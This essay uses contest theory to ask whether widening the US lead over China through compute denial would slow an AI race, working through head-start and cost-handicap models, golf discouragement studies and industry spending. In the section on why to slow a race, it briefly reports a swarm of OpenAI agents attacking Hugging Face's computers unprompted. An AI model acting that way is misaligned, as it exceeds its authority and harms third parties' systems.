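# Widening a Technology Lead to Slow an AI Race

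## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Contest theory is a branch of economics about competitions, such as lawsuits, elections and patent races, in which everyone puts in money or effort but only some win. One of its best-known results is that rivals tend to put in the most when they are equally strong, because a little extra effort from either could change the outcome. When one is much stronger, the weaker has little reason to try hard for a prize it probably won't win, and the stronger can then ease off.

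The usual lesson is that anyone who wants competitors to try hard should match them evenly. Conversely, someone who thought their spending was harmful could make them as unequal as possible and expect both to spend less. Applied to AI, this suggests that the United States could slow its race with China by widening its own lead, for example through compute denial, which means keeping advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or data-center access from a rival. This seems odd at first, since most people would expect a policy for winning a race to speed it up.

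### Contests, head starts and handicaps

*Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests* (Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee, 2023) defines a contest as a game in which players spend resources they cannot get back, and each player's chance of success rises with their own spending relative to everyone else's. The prize is what players hope to win, and effort is what they spend to win it, whether money, hours or computing power. Total effort is the sum of all players' effort.

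Two architects, Ana and Ben, are competing for the commission to build a school. Each draws up plans unpaid, and the loser's plans go unused. The commission is the prize, and the hours spent drawing are the effort. If Ana designed a similar school last year and can reuse half the drawings, she has a head start, which is the progress she has already made, measured by the effort Ben would need to match it. If instead both start from scratch but Ben has to pay a freelancer double for every drawing, he has a cost handicap, which is a rise in what he must pay for each unit of progress. Ben has to make up a head start only once, but a cost handicap affects every drawing he needs.

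An AI race has the same parts. For example, an American and a Chinese developer might each be trying to build the first system that can carry out AI research by itself. The prize is the commercial and military advantage the system would bring, and the effort is the chips, electricity and salaries that go into building it. The leader's existing models and know-how are a head start. An export ban that forces the follower to smuggle chips or use slower domestic ones imposes a cost handicap.

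The rule for picking the winner matters too. The competition is an all-pay auction if the school's jury always chooses the better plans, and a lottery contest if better plans only improve the odds of winning. Economists call how much a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning the contest's decisiveness.

### Effort as a goal and effort as waste

Most contests are designed to increase effort, whether the designer is a sales manager who wants more sales or the sponsor of a prize who wants more research. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that golf clubs handicap their best players and racecourses put extra weight on favorite horses to keep the competition exciting. Unless it states otherwise, their survey assumes that the designer wants to maximize total effort. The experiment in *Designing Contests Between Heterogeneous Contestants* (2016) also aimed to increase effort.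 Caps on bids and tie-breaking rules that favored the weaker side reduced the discouragement effect, in which both sides put in less effort when one is much stronger. According to *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (2025), head starts usually fail to maximize effort because they partly substitute for it.

An older line of work treats effort as a loss. In the 1960s, economists tried to measure what tariffs and monopolies cost society and kept getting very small estimates. Gordon Tullock argued in a 1967 article, since reprinted as *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (2008), that these estimates left out what people spend to obtain a tariff or a monopoly in the first place. Similarly, a burglary only moves a bicycle from one owner to another, but society loses the useful work the burglar could have done and what the neighbors now spend on locks. Anne Krueger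 later named the pursuit of such transfers rent-seeking. In *The economic theory of rent seeking* (2012), Tollison states that transfers turn into social costs when people use up real resources to capture them.

The losses can be large. Suppose several equally strong firms lobby for the same tariff, and each firm's chance of getting it is proportional to its spending. Hinnosaar (2018) sets out the standard calculation in *Optimal sequential contests*. Two such firms together spend half of what the tariff is worth, and ten spend nine-tenths of it. In *Extractive Contest Design*, Kawamori (2020) proves that in equilibrium, where no contestant could do better by changing only its own effort, total effort never exceeds the prize's value to the contestant who values it most.

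A contest designer who considers effort wasteful should do the opposite of one who wants more of it. For example, Hinnosaar proves that contestants exert more total effort when later ones can see the efforts of earlier ones. Research competitions should therefore publish everyone's efforts, while lobbying rules should hide them because lobbying effort is wasteful. Similarly, if total effort peaks when contestants are evenly matched, a designer who wants more effort should make them more equal, and one who wants less should make them as unequal as possible.

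It matters who the designer is. Kawamori notes that a politician who collects contributions from lobbyists wants them to spend as much as possible, while the public would presumably prefer that they spend nothing. Some contests, such as war, have no designer, as Chowdhury and colleagues point out. An AI race has no neutral organizer. The US government comes closest, because its control over chips lets it change the contestants' relative strength, but it openly supports one of them.

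### Why slow an AI race at all

AI development is not waste in Tullock's sense, because an AI laboratory may produce medicines and software that people want, whereas a burglar produces nothing. The objection is to the speed of development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the general case that racing would leave less time to solve the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), draw money and attention away from safety research, and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research.

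*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gives two reasons for slowing AI development. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of that year because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if developers spent it on alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a halt infeasible and undesirable.

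There is also some theoretical support for blaming the contest itself. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs take 18 months when they race, and would take 69 under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research. Racing also raises the risk of catastrophe, and Gan attributes 65 percent of the difference to the contest for the prize, averaged over two accounting methods. The rest arises because each lab bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. These numbers follow from assumptions, not measurements. The 18 months and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed are both inputs. If that chance is 25 percent instead, the contest's share drops to 44 percent.

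Still, Gan does not recommend a wider lead. In the model, the contest disappears when every lab publishes its findings at once, because then no lab can get ahead. Perfect equality can therefore calm a race too, provided that nobody can break the tie by spending more. In contest theory, equality intensifies a race when a little more effort can break the tie.

### Three reasons for wanting a lead

People who want the United States to stay ahead of China usually aren't thinking of contest theory. People give three reasons for wanting that lead, and the three are easy to confuse.

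The contest-theory argument is that a wider lead discourages the follower. The follower could keep racing but no longer finds it worthwhile, so it cuts its budget, and the leader, with nobody close behind, cuts its own. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) dispute this account in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*. They find that it has no robust theoretical foundation in one-round contests, and they give an example in which unequal contestants spend more than equal ones. Laboratory evidence is mixed. In March and Sahm's (2016) experiments, reported in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, people invested less against a stronger opponent but did not cut back against a weaker one. That result is a problem for applying the argument to AI, because the leader sets the frontier, the capability of the most advanced contestant.

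A follower may also slow down because it lacks the means to race, even if it wants to race as much as ever. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) relies largely on this reason. It argues that Chinese labs have the talent but too little computing power to keep up, and that tighter controls could lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It also describes the Chinese Communist Party as highly motivated and as having put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, and nothing in the paper suggests that China is losing the will to compete. A shortage of chips in China also gives American labs no reason to slow down. Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line and expects an ongoing competition for advantage. If that is right, the follower always has something left to compete for, which makes it harder to discourage.

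The buffer reason is that a lead gives the leader time to work on safety. In an interview with ChinaTalk, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, Amodei imagined a two-year American lead. The United States could spend six months of it making its systems safe and still be ahead. He thought it could stay ahead by accelerating or by holding back its rival, and he preferred to rely more on the second because acceleration leaves less time for care. The buffer can help even if the follower doesn't change its plans, but only if the leader chooses to use the time for safety. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's later position that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Six months spent on testing shrink the lead by six months, unless the follower loses time as well.

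Amodei came closer to contest theory elsewhere in the interview, when he said it would be rational for both countries to keep pushing if they were neck and neck. That may well explain why an even race is fast, but it does not establish that an uneven one would be slow.

Evidence can help distinguish the three reasons. If the follower is discouraged, it spends less. If it lacks capacity, it may spend more than before and get less for it. If the leader is using its buffer, it holds back models it could have released. So if a chip ban prompted Beijing to double its semiconductor budget, that would be evidence against discouragement but not against the capacity reason.

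### What the argument needs

For a wider lead to slow an AI race through discouragement, seven things have to be true:

1. Inequality has to lower total effort in the particular kind of contest that AI developers are in, and for the particular advantage (a head start or a cost handicap) that policy creates.
2. Lower spending has to mean slower progress, above all at the frontier.
3. The gap has to open between the contestants whose rivalry sets the pace, because a lead over China may do little to calm American labs that are racing one another.
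4. The lead has to last long enough for the follower to stop trying to close it.
5. Where one side's disaster would harm everyone, the wider gap must not make anyone more reckless, as it did in the experiment behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).
6. Losing must cost the follower little beyond the missed prize, since a country that expects defeat to bring military domination has reason to keep spending from far behind.
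7. The follower must have no attractive way to drag the leader back, a real concern if, as Bauschard warns, an overwhelming American lead looks to Beijing like a closing window.

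## How unequal contestants come to spend less

Suppose the school commission is worth $100,000 to each architect, and both know it. Ana and Ben decide at the same time how much to spend on drawings, and neither knows what the other will spend. Each wants the highest average profit.

*Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (Hillman and Riley, 1989) models contests in which one side values the prize more than the other. The model explains why lobbyists spend so little compared with the value of the favors governments hand out, and why so few people lobby for them. Contenders who value the prize less tend to stay away. Much the same reasoning applies when rivals value the prize equally but one is stronger.

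### An even contest uses up the prize

The first case is an all-pay auction, in which the jury always chooses the better plans. Ana and Ben are equally good, meaning that a dollar buys either of them the same amount of progress.

Neither contestant can settle on a fixed amount. If Ana could count on Ben to spend 30, she would spend 31 and win. Ben would foresee this and spend 32, and they would keep outbidding each other until they got close to 100. At that point, whoever expected to lose would do better to spend nothing. The other could then win with a token amount, and the bidding would start again from the bottom. This cycle stops only if neither can predict what the other will spend. Each therefore uses what economists call a mixed strategy, picking an amount at random with probabilities the rival can't exploit.

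In equilibrium, each contestant must be equally likely to spend any amount between 0 and 100. If Ana chooses her spending this way and Ben spends x, he wins with probability x/100. His expected winnings are therefore x, so he breaks even on average whatever amount in that range he spends. The same is true of Ana. Each spends 50 on average, so expected total effort is 100, the full value of the prize. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, prove that two equal contestants have no other equilibrium. In a single contest, though, total effort could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost 200.

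Companies set their budgets deliberately, but each has to commit its money while guessing at the other's plans. The randomness represents that uncertainty.

### What a head start does

Now suppose Ana can reuse old drawings that Ben would have to spend 40 to match. Ben will never spend more than 100, because the commission isn't worth more than that to him. Ana can therefore guarantee a win, and a profit of almost 40, by spending slightly more than 60 on new work.

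If Ben spends less than 40, he can't beat even the drawings Ana already has, so he should either spend nothing or spend more than 40. *Head Starts in Contests* (Siegel, 2011) works out the probabilities. Ben spends nothing 40 percent of the time, and otherwise picks an amount between 40 and 100. Ana adds nothing to her old drawings 40 percent of the time, and otherwise adds between 0 and 60.

Ben stays out 40 percent of the time because any other rate would lead Ana to act in a way that makes him change it. If he stayed out 70 percent of the time, she could do nothing and make 70 on average. She might then stop drawing altogether, and Ben could take the commission for 41. If he stayed out only 20 percent of the time, doing nothing would earn her 20, which is less than she can guarantee by working. She would therefore always do some work, Ben's cheapest entries would have no chance of winning,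 and he would stay out more often. When he stays out exactly 40 percent of the time, doing nothing earns Ana as much as working does, and she sometimes does nothing.

For any head start a below 100, Ana spends (100 − a)²/200 on average and Ben spends (100² − a²)/200, for a total of 100 − a.

| Ana's head start | Ana's average spending | Ben's average spending | Total effort | Chance that Ben spends nothing | Chance that Ana wins |
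|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0% | 50% |
| 20 | 32 | 48 | 80 | 20% | 52% |
| 40 | 18 | 42 | 60 | 40% | 58% |
| 80 | 2 | 18 | 20 | 80% | 82% |

Ben outspends Ana in every row where she has a head start. Siegel proves that with head starts, the weaker contestant always spends at least as much as the stronger one. Most of the early saving comes from Ana. When her head start is 20, she has cut her spending by 18 and Ben has cut his by 2. "Discouragement effect" is therefore a slightly misleading name, at least for head starts, because a modest chance that the follower won't compete lets the leader spend much less, even when the follower has barely changed its behavior.

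With a head start of 40 against him, Ben spends 70 on average when he enters, compared with 50 in the even contest. The theory is therefore hard to test on a single race, because it predicts only that average spending falls once the contests he stays out of are counted. If China responded to a wider American lead with a very large AI budget, discouragement might have failed, or this might be one of the occasions when a discouraged follower spends heavily.

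A quicker way to get total effort is to subtract the two contestants' profits from the prize of 100, since they have spent whatever they don't keep as profit. *All-Pay Contests* (Siegel, 2008) shows how to find those profits without working out anyone's probabilities. The follower has a limit beyond which winning is no longer worth the effort. The leader's average profit is what it would have left after going exactly that far and winning, and the follower's is zero. Ben's limit is 100. Ana could reach it by spending 100 − a, which would leave her with a, so total effort is 100 − a.

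### What a cost handicap does

Now suppose Ana has no old drawings, but Ben has to pay c dollars for progress that costs Ana one dollar. If c is 2, Ben will buy at most 50 units of progress, because those would cost him the full $100 the commission is worth. Ana could match that for $50 and come out $50 ahead. Total effort is then 100 − 50 = 50, and for any c of at least 1 it is 100/c.

Unequal costs reduce spending in a similar way. When c is 2, Ben stays out half the time and otherwise aims for between 0 and 50 units of progress. Ana always competes but no longer needs to aim higher than 50. Each spends 25 on average, whereas their spending differed in the contest with a head start, but Ben's 25 buys only 12.5 units. Baye and colleagues point out that someone who pays double for progress behaves just like someone who values the prize half as much. Results about unequal valuations therefore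 also apply to unequal costs.

Now make the competition a lottery contest, in which Ana wins with probability x/(x + y), where x is her progress and y is Ben's. Neither has to be unpredictable now, because beating the rival by a hair no longer wins the whole commission. Each keeps spending until the last dollar adds exactly one dollar's worth of winning chances:

- For Ana, this means 100y/(x + y)² = 1.
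- For Ben, whose progress costs more, it means 100x/(x + y)² = c.

Dividing one equation by the other gives x = cy. Ana makes c times as much progress as Ben, but each unit of progress costs Ben c times as much, so they spend the same amount. Each spends 100c/(1 + c)², for a total of 200c/(1 + c)². In *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026) find that two unequal rivals also spend equal amounts when they fight several lottery contests at once.

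| Ben's cost handicap (c) | Spending, all-pay auction | Spending, lottery contest | Progress, all-pay auction | Progress, lottery contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 44.4 | 37.5 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 25 | 32 | 15.6 | 20 |

Doubling Ben's costs halves spending in the all-pay auction but cuts it by only a ninth in the lottery contest. The all-pay auction starts out twice as expensive, and ends up cheaper once the handicap passes about 2.4. Progress falls faster than spending in both, because part of what Ben still spends goes on higher prices. (These columns add the two contestants' progress together, which is not the same as the progress of whoever is ahead.)

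Head starts also work differently in a lottery contest. If Ana and Ben start level, each spends 25. If Ana gets a head start of 10, she spends 15, which brings her total back to 25, and Ben still spends 25. The entire saving comes from the leader. Ben begins to spend less only when the head start exceeds 25 and Ana has nothing left to cut. With a head start of 40, Ana spends nothing and Ben spends about 23.

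If luck plays a large part in the AI race, a head start in models and know-how reduces spending only if the leader chooses to slow down, and a leader with other reasons to keep going won't. Denying a rival compute raises its costs, which gives both sides a reason to spend less whether or not luck plays a large part.

A government could also widen the gap by making its own side keener to win. *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations* (Nti, 1999) studies this in lottery contests. Both contestants spend more when the prize becomes more valuable to the underdog, but when it becomes more valuable to the favorite, the favorite spends more and the underdog less. Suppose Ana and Ben have equal costs, and the commission's value rises from 100 to 200 for Ana but stays at 100 for Ben. Total effort in the lottery contest rises from 50 to 66.7, even though the contest is less equal. In an all-pay auction,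 it falls from 100 to 75.

The two policies can also work against each other. Doubling Ben's costs cuts spending in the lottery contest from 50 to 44.4, but if winning also becomes worth twice as much to Ana, spending rises to 48. A government that restricts a rival's chips while promising its own companies a bigger reward for winning could undo most of the reduction in spending.

### Why decisiveness matters

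The all-pay auction and the lottery contest lie on the same scale of decisiveness, measured by a number r. Suppose a contestant's odds of winning are the ratio of its progress to its rival's, raised to the power r. In the lottery contest described above, r is 1, and a contestant with twice its rival's progress wins two times in three. If r is 2, the same contestant wins four times in five. As r grows without limit, the contestant with more progress becomes certain to win, and the contest becomes an all-pay auction.

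Contestants can spend as much as they would in an all-pay auction even when the one with more progress is far from certain to win. When r is at most 2, two equal contestants together spend 50 times r, which reaches the full prize of 100 when r is 2. Kawamori proves that two equal contestants always use up the whole prize when r is exactly 2. Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, cites a result by Alcalde and Dahm that whenever r is at least 2, there is an equilibrium in which unequal contestants also spend what they would in an all-pay auction. Yet when r is 2, a contestant with 10 percent more progress than the rival wins only about 55 percent of the time.

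Decisiveness matters most when the handicap is small. If Ben's costs rise by 10 percent, spending drops from 100 to 90.9 in the all-pay auction but only from 50 to 49.9 in the lottery contest.

A small handicap barely changes total effort in the lottery contest, because the value of an extra dollar depends on how close the contest is, and the contest remains close. Total effort equals 200 × p × (1 − p), where p is Ana's chance of winning. At even odds, it is 50. When Ben's costs are 10 percent higher, Ana's chance rises to 52.4 percent and total effort falls only to about 49.9. Total effort is highest at even odds, and small changes in the odds around that point barely reduce it.

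In an all-pay auction, total spending is highest when the contestants are equal and falls sharply once one has even a small advantage. If Ben's costs are 10 percent higher, he would lose money by spending more than 90.9, even if he won, so Ana can guarantee herself a profit of nearly 9.1 by spending just over that amount. Each dollar of that profit is a dollar that the contest no longer uses up. The lottery contest has no comparable drop because no amount of spending could guarantee Ana a profit there.

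It isn't obvious where an AI race falls on this scale, because there is no good way to measure decisiveness in a race that nobody has won yet. If the first developer to automate AI research gained an advantage that nobody could overcome, and if chips and money reliably decided who that was, an all-pay auction would be a reasonable model. If a lucky idea could put the follower in front, a lottery contest would be a better model, and somewhat tighter export controls would barely change total spending.

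### When rivals don't know each other's strength

So far, Ana and Ben have each known exactly what the commission is worth to the other. Kirkegaard considers this assumption unrealistic and drops it. In his version of the all-pay auction, each contestant knows what the prize is worth to them but has only a rough idea of what it is worth to their rival.

The sharp peak then disappears. If the jury counts each dollar Ben spends as slightly less than a dollar, which amounts to a small cost handicap, total effort hardly changes. Larger handicaps still reduce it, but by less than under full information. For example, if each contestant's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, Kirkegaard's formulas give a total effort of 33.3 when costs are equal, 30 when Ben pays double and 22.2 when he pays four times as much. Under full information, the same handicaps cut spending from 100 to 50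 and then 25.

Making one contestant slightly keener makes both spend more on average, the opposite of what Hillman and Riley found. When Ben badly wants the commission, he has to spend more to keep up with a keener Ana, and this outweighs the cases in which he hardly wants it and gives up. In the example with equally likely values, total spending keeps rising until Ana's highest possible value for the commission is about 12 times Ben's.

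Kirkegaard shows that this reversal happens however slight the uncertainty is, provided there is some chance, even a tiny one, that the prize is worth almost nothing to a contestant. That might be true of an architect with plenty of other work. It is harder to believe that the American or Chinese government places so little value on advanced AI, so the reversal may not apply to them. But they are uncertain about each other's costs and intentions, which is a reason to doubt that a small advantage would have the immediate effect it has in the simplest all-pay model.

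### When nobody spends anything

If the asymmetry is large enough, spending on the contest can fall to zero. Suppose Ana's old drawings would cost Ben 100 or more to match. He can't profit from competing even if he is certain to win, so he stays out. Ana knows this and adds nothing. In a similar example from Siegel, three firms could lobby for a valuable monopoly, but none spends anything because one has a large enough initial advantage. In the lottery contest, too, nobody spends anything once the head start reaches 100.

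A cost handicap never reduces total effort all the way to zero. If Ben's costs were 100 times Ana's, total effort would be 1 in the all-pay auction and about 2 in the lottery contest. Ben would still try occasionally, and Ana would have to guard against it.

However, the head start has to be large compared with the prize, so a given lead reduces spending less when people believe more is at stake. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to end an AI race this way. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States and China each thought winning was worth $5 trillion, and that China would need to spend $500 billion to match what American developers already have. That would be an enormous lead by most standards, but on the scale used here it is a head start of 10, and it would reduce all-pay spending by 10 percent. If both countries decided that winning was worth $50 trillion, the same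 lead would reduce it by 1 percent.

A cost handicap, by contrast, reduces spending by the same proportion however large the prize is. Doubling the follower's costs halves all-pay spending whether the prize is worth a thousand dollars or a trillion, although half the spending on a trillion-dollar prize is still a very large sum. In these models, compute denial is therefore more likely to calm a high-stakes race by making the follower's progress more expensive than by adding to the leader's accumulated lead.

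### Do people actually get discouraged?

The best-known field test is Jennifer Brown's 2011 study of professional golf, *Quitters Never Win*. Tiger Woods played in some tournaments and skipped others, so Brown could compare the same golfers' scores with and without him. According to Scientific American's *Tiger Woods Made Other Golfers Worse*, the others took 0.8 more strokes over a four-round tournament when Woods was competing, and the effect was strongest among the top-ranked players. That is a small share of the roughly 280 strokes a professional takes over four rounds, but one stroke can decide a tournament. *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011) reports Brown's estimate that Woods, who earned $54.5 million on the tour between 1999 and 2006, would have earned $48.4 million if his presence hadn't affected his rivals' play.

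Golfers might have scored worse because they were nervous, or because they tried risky shots when nothing else would beat Woods, rather than because they made less effort. Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons* reports that Brown found no evidence of riskier play and no statistically significant sign of intimidation. The effect also vanished when Woods was in a slump, as one would expect if the others were responding to their chances of winning.

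Later work has weakened the finding considerably. In *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017) repeated the golf study with their own data and looked for the same effect around three other dominant athletes: the golfer Annika Sörenstam and the skiers Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn. Their estimates for men's golf were close to Brown's, but they couldn't rule out that Woods had no effect on highly ranked rivals. They also found no reliable effect on highly ranked athletes in the other three settings. In women's skiing, they found weak evidence that lower-ranked competitors did better against a superstar.

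Babington and colleagues also describe two earlier challenges. Connolly and Rendleman (2014) reported that Brown's result did not hold up when they added missing tournaments, or when they adjusted for conditions that affect everyone at a tournament. Brown had said in a footnote that adjusting for such conditions made little difference. Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo (2009) used the tour's almost random assignment of playing partners, and found that golfers paired with Woods did no worse than the rest.

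Golf is an imperfect test of the theory because tournaments have dozens of players and pay well for second place, so someone who can't beat Woods still has reason to try. Other studies cited by Babington and colleagues support the theory. Boudreau and others found that less skilled programmers did worse when stars took part in their contests, and Herbertz and Sliwka found that people cut their effort when the tournament favored somebody else. Discouragement probably does happen in some settings, but the golf and skiing results suggest that it can be too small to detect even when one competitor is far better than the rest.

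March and Sahm found in the laboratory that people didn't ease off against weaker opponents, which is more troubling for a policy of widening a lead. In the models above, the leader accounts for half of the saving when the follower has a cost handicap and for more than half when the leader has a head start. If real leaders don't ease off either, most of the saving from a head start won't happen.

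## Whether less spending means slower progress

Total effort includes the loser's spending, but the frontier depends only on the contestant who gets furthest. When Ana and Ben are evenly matched in an all-pay auction, they spend 100 between them on average, of which 66.7 goes into the better set of plans. The other third goes into the losing plans, which nobody uses.

A policy that made both competitors spend less could cut mostly duplicated work and barely slow progress at the frontier. Whether AI advances more slowly depends on how the policy affects the best system, and that effect depends on how the leader got its lead.

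### Two ways to create the same lead

Suppose Ana and Ben start level. Then either a sponsor gives Ana extra drawings worth 40, or a fire destroys 40 worth of Ben's drawings. Either event leaves Ana 40 ahead, and total effort is 60 in both cases because it depends only on the size of the lead.

To find the frontier, we measure progress from Ben's starting point, which puts Ana at 40. Under Siegel's probabilities, each contestant has an s/100 chance of finishing at or below any level s between 40 and 100. The better plans are at or below s only if both sets are, and the chance of that is (s/100)².

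For a prize V and a head start a, the higher score averages a plus the integral of 1 − (s/V)² from a to V, or 2V/3 + a³/(3V²). That is 66.7 with no head start and 68.8 with a head start of 40. The frontier is 68.8 if the sponsor advanced Ana, because Ben still stands at the original starting point. It is only 28.8 if the fire set Ben back, because he then stands 40 below that point.

In both cases the contest adds 28.8 to what Ana already had, compared with 66.7 in an even race. So a lead slows later progress. But the sponsor's gift had already moved the frontier forward by 40, which slightly more than makes up the difference.

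Changes in cost give a similar contrast. If Ben's costs double, he stays out half the time and neither contestant aims higher than 50. The chance that both are at or below s is then (s/50) × (1/2 + s/100), and the average frontier is 29.2. If Ana's costs halve instead, Ben can still afford to go as far as 100, so she has to aim twice as high and the average frontier is 58.3.

| What creates the advantage (all-pay auction) | Total effort | Expected frontier |
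|---|---|---|
| Nothing (even race) | 100 | 66.7 |
| Ana gains 40 | 60 | 68.8 |
| Ben loses 40 | 60 | 28.8 |
| Ana's costs halve | 50 | 58.3 |
| Ben's costs double | 50 | 29.2 |

(Total effort here excludes what the sponsor pays.) Subsidizing the leader and denying the follower are therefore not interchangeable, although both widen the lead. A government that looked only at the contestants' spending couldn't tell the two policies apart.

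The contrast is sharper in a lottery contest. Either halving Ana's costs or doubling Ben's reduces total spending from 50 to 44.4, but the frontier rises from 25 to 44.4 in the first case and falls to 22.2 in the second. Because luck matters, extra progress always improves Ana's odds, so she makes more drawings when they are cheaper.

In a lottery contest, a head start replaces effort, as *Optimal Favoritism in All-Pay Auctions and Lottery Contests* (Franke, Leininger and Wasser, 2016) shows. Setting the follower back by a fixed amount may therefore achieve nothing. Suppose Ana and Ben each have old drawings worth 10 and Ben loses his. He spends 10 more to replace them, which raises total effort from 30 to 40, while Ana changes nothing and the frontier stays at 25.

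### When the rivals are unsure of each other

In *On optimal head starts in all-pay auctions*, Seel and Wasser (2014) study head starts under the kind of uncertainty that Kirkegaard considered, with the prize's value to each contestant equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Any head start lowers expected total effort, but the expected highest effort rises as the head start grows to about 16, then falls. A follower who badly wants the prize spends more to overcome the handicap, even though the leader and the less eager followers spend less.

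By their formulas, the highest effort rises only from 25 to about 25.3, while total effort falls from 33.3 to 31.2. But they count only new effort, treating the head start as a jury's bias rather than real progress. If the head start consists of real drawings, their equilibrium strategies give a frontier of (100 + a)²/400 when the lead comes from advancing Ana and (100 − a)²/400 when it comes from setting Ben back. For a lead of 40, the frontier is 49 if Ana is advanced and 9 if Ben is set back, compared with 25 in an even race. Under this kind of uncertainty, helping the leader clearly speeds up the frontier.

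Highest effort can also vary much more than total effort when contestants move in turn. *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures* (2019) compares two contests in which total effort differs by 5 percent but the highest effort differs by 28 percent.

### How much capability the money buys

Returns to spending on AI research probably diminish, though this report has so far assumed that each dollar buys the same amount of progress. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power a lab puts into research only doubles the pace of that research. In that model, a lab that cuts research from 50 to 25 percent of its computing power reaches the end of the takeoff period after 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is short partly because the lab's total computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages of research.

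Under the same assumption, that capability rises with the square root of the work put in, doubling Ben's costs in his all-pay auction with Ana lowers the expected capability of the better plans by about 35 percent instead of 56 percent, though spending still falls by half. Gan assumes the square root rather than estimating it, but with any diminishing returns, a large cut in research budgets causes a proportionally smaller cut in speed.

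### What a leader would build without a rival

If Ben retired, Ana would do almost no work, because in the model the only reason to draw is to beat him. An AI developer has reasons to do research besides beating a rival. It can sell a better AI system to customers or use it for scientific research, and its government may want it for military purposes whether or not a rival has anything similar. So a developer with no competition would still carry out any research that earned more than it cost.

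Suppose each of the first 50 units of progress would bring in more than a dollar from customers, and each later unit less than a dollar. Ana would do those 50 even without Ben. Removing him can only eliminate the work beyond 50, so a policy that appears to lower the frontier to 28.8 would leave it at 50.

Customer demand would probably now sustain a high level of AI development even without a race. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI told investors that its quarterly revenue had jumped nearly 50 percent to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Customers pay these sums for tools they find useful, and most would presumably still want better ones if no Chinese lab existed.

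Spending is even larger. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the same quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They expected to spend $720–740 billion in all of 2026.

It's hard to say how much of this spending would continue without a race. Revenue doesn't prove that the next model will pay for itself, and Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter. Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more cash than they brought in. They may be overspending because they fear falling behind, or they may expect the data centers to earn the money back later. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the spending as a response to a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity, and said it might be more convenient to spread it over 25 years. A company without competitors could spread its spending out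 more.

Some of the revenue also depends on rivalry. If Anthropic wins a customer from OpenAI, it gains revenue but the industry may not. A lone developer would have no rivals to win customers from, and sales of its improved model would partly replace sales of its older one. So the floor is lower than current revenue suggests, although it is surely well above zero.

Gan's model illustrates how slowly labs might go without a race. When the prize no longer depends on who arrives first, the three labs take 55 months instead of 18. They keep going because they would rather have the benefits sooner. However, the model leaves out what labs earn from customers along the way, so it doesn't show how fast a profitable lab would go without a race.

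The leader may also have to stay ahead of what the follower has already built. Suppose a ban stops Ben's further work in a lottery contest, but he keeps drawings worth 10 and can still submit them. Under the formulas in Franke and colleagues, Ana would spend 21.6 if she started from nothing, nearly as much as the 25 she would spend against an equal and active rival. A Chinese lab that stopped training new models could likewise still sell or give away its old ones.

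### What denying chips does directly

Compute denial also slows the follower directly by leaving it fewer chips, however determined it is. On Gan's assumption about returns, halving the follower's research chips would reduce its pace to about 71 percent of what it would otherwise be.

The leader still has all its chips, though, so the frontier slows only to the extent that the follower would otherwise have overtaken the leader, or that the leader responds by easing off. In the all-pay model, the leader does ease off. If a ban meant that Ben could never make more than 30 units of progress, however much he spent, Ana could guarantee a win by going slightly beyond 30, and competition would give her no reason to go further. Whether a real leader would stop there depends on the floor.

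If factories are already making as many advanced chips as they can, those that a Chinese company can't buy will go to someone else, probably American companies. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, quotes Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, telling analysts in October 2026 that the company still had more demand than it could meet.

Suppose a ban sets Ben back 20 units of progress in the all-pay auction. If nobody else gets his chips, Ana's lead is 20, total effort is 80 and the frontier is 46.9. If Ana gets all of them, her lead is 40 and total effort drops to 60, but the frontier rises to 48.8. Diverting the chips to Ana therefore makes the ban look more successful when measured by spending, but slightly undoes its effect on progress. Any fall in the price of chips for American labs would also increase the amount of research that pays for itself,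 which would raise the floor.

Diversion matters less in the long run if chipmakers respond to losing Chinese customers by building fewer factories. How much it matters also depends on what the government restricts. A ban on selling finished chips lets other buyers take those chips, whereas a ban on selling chipmaking equipment can prevent the follower's chips from being made. The equipment might still go to a factory that supplies the leader.

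### Compute prices, speed and safety

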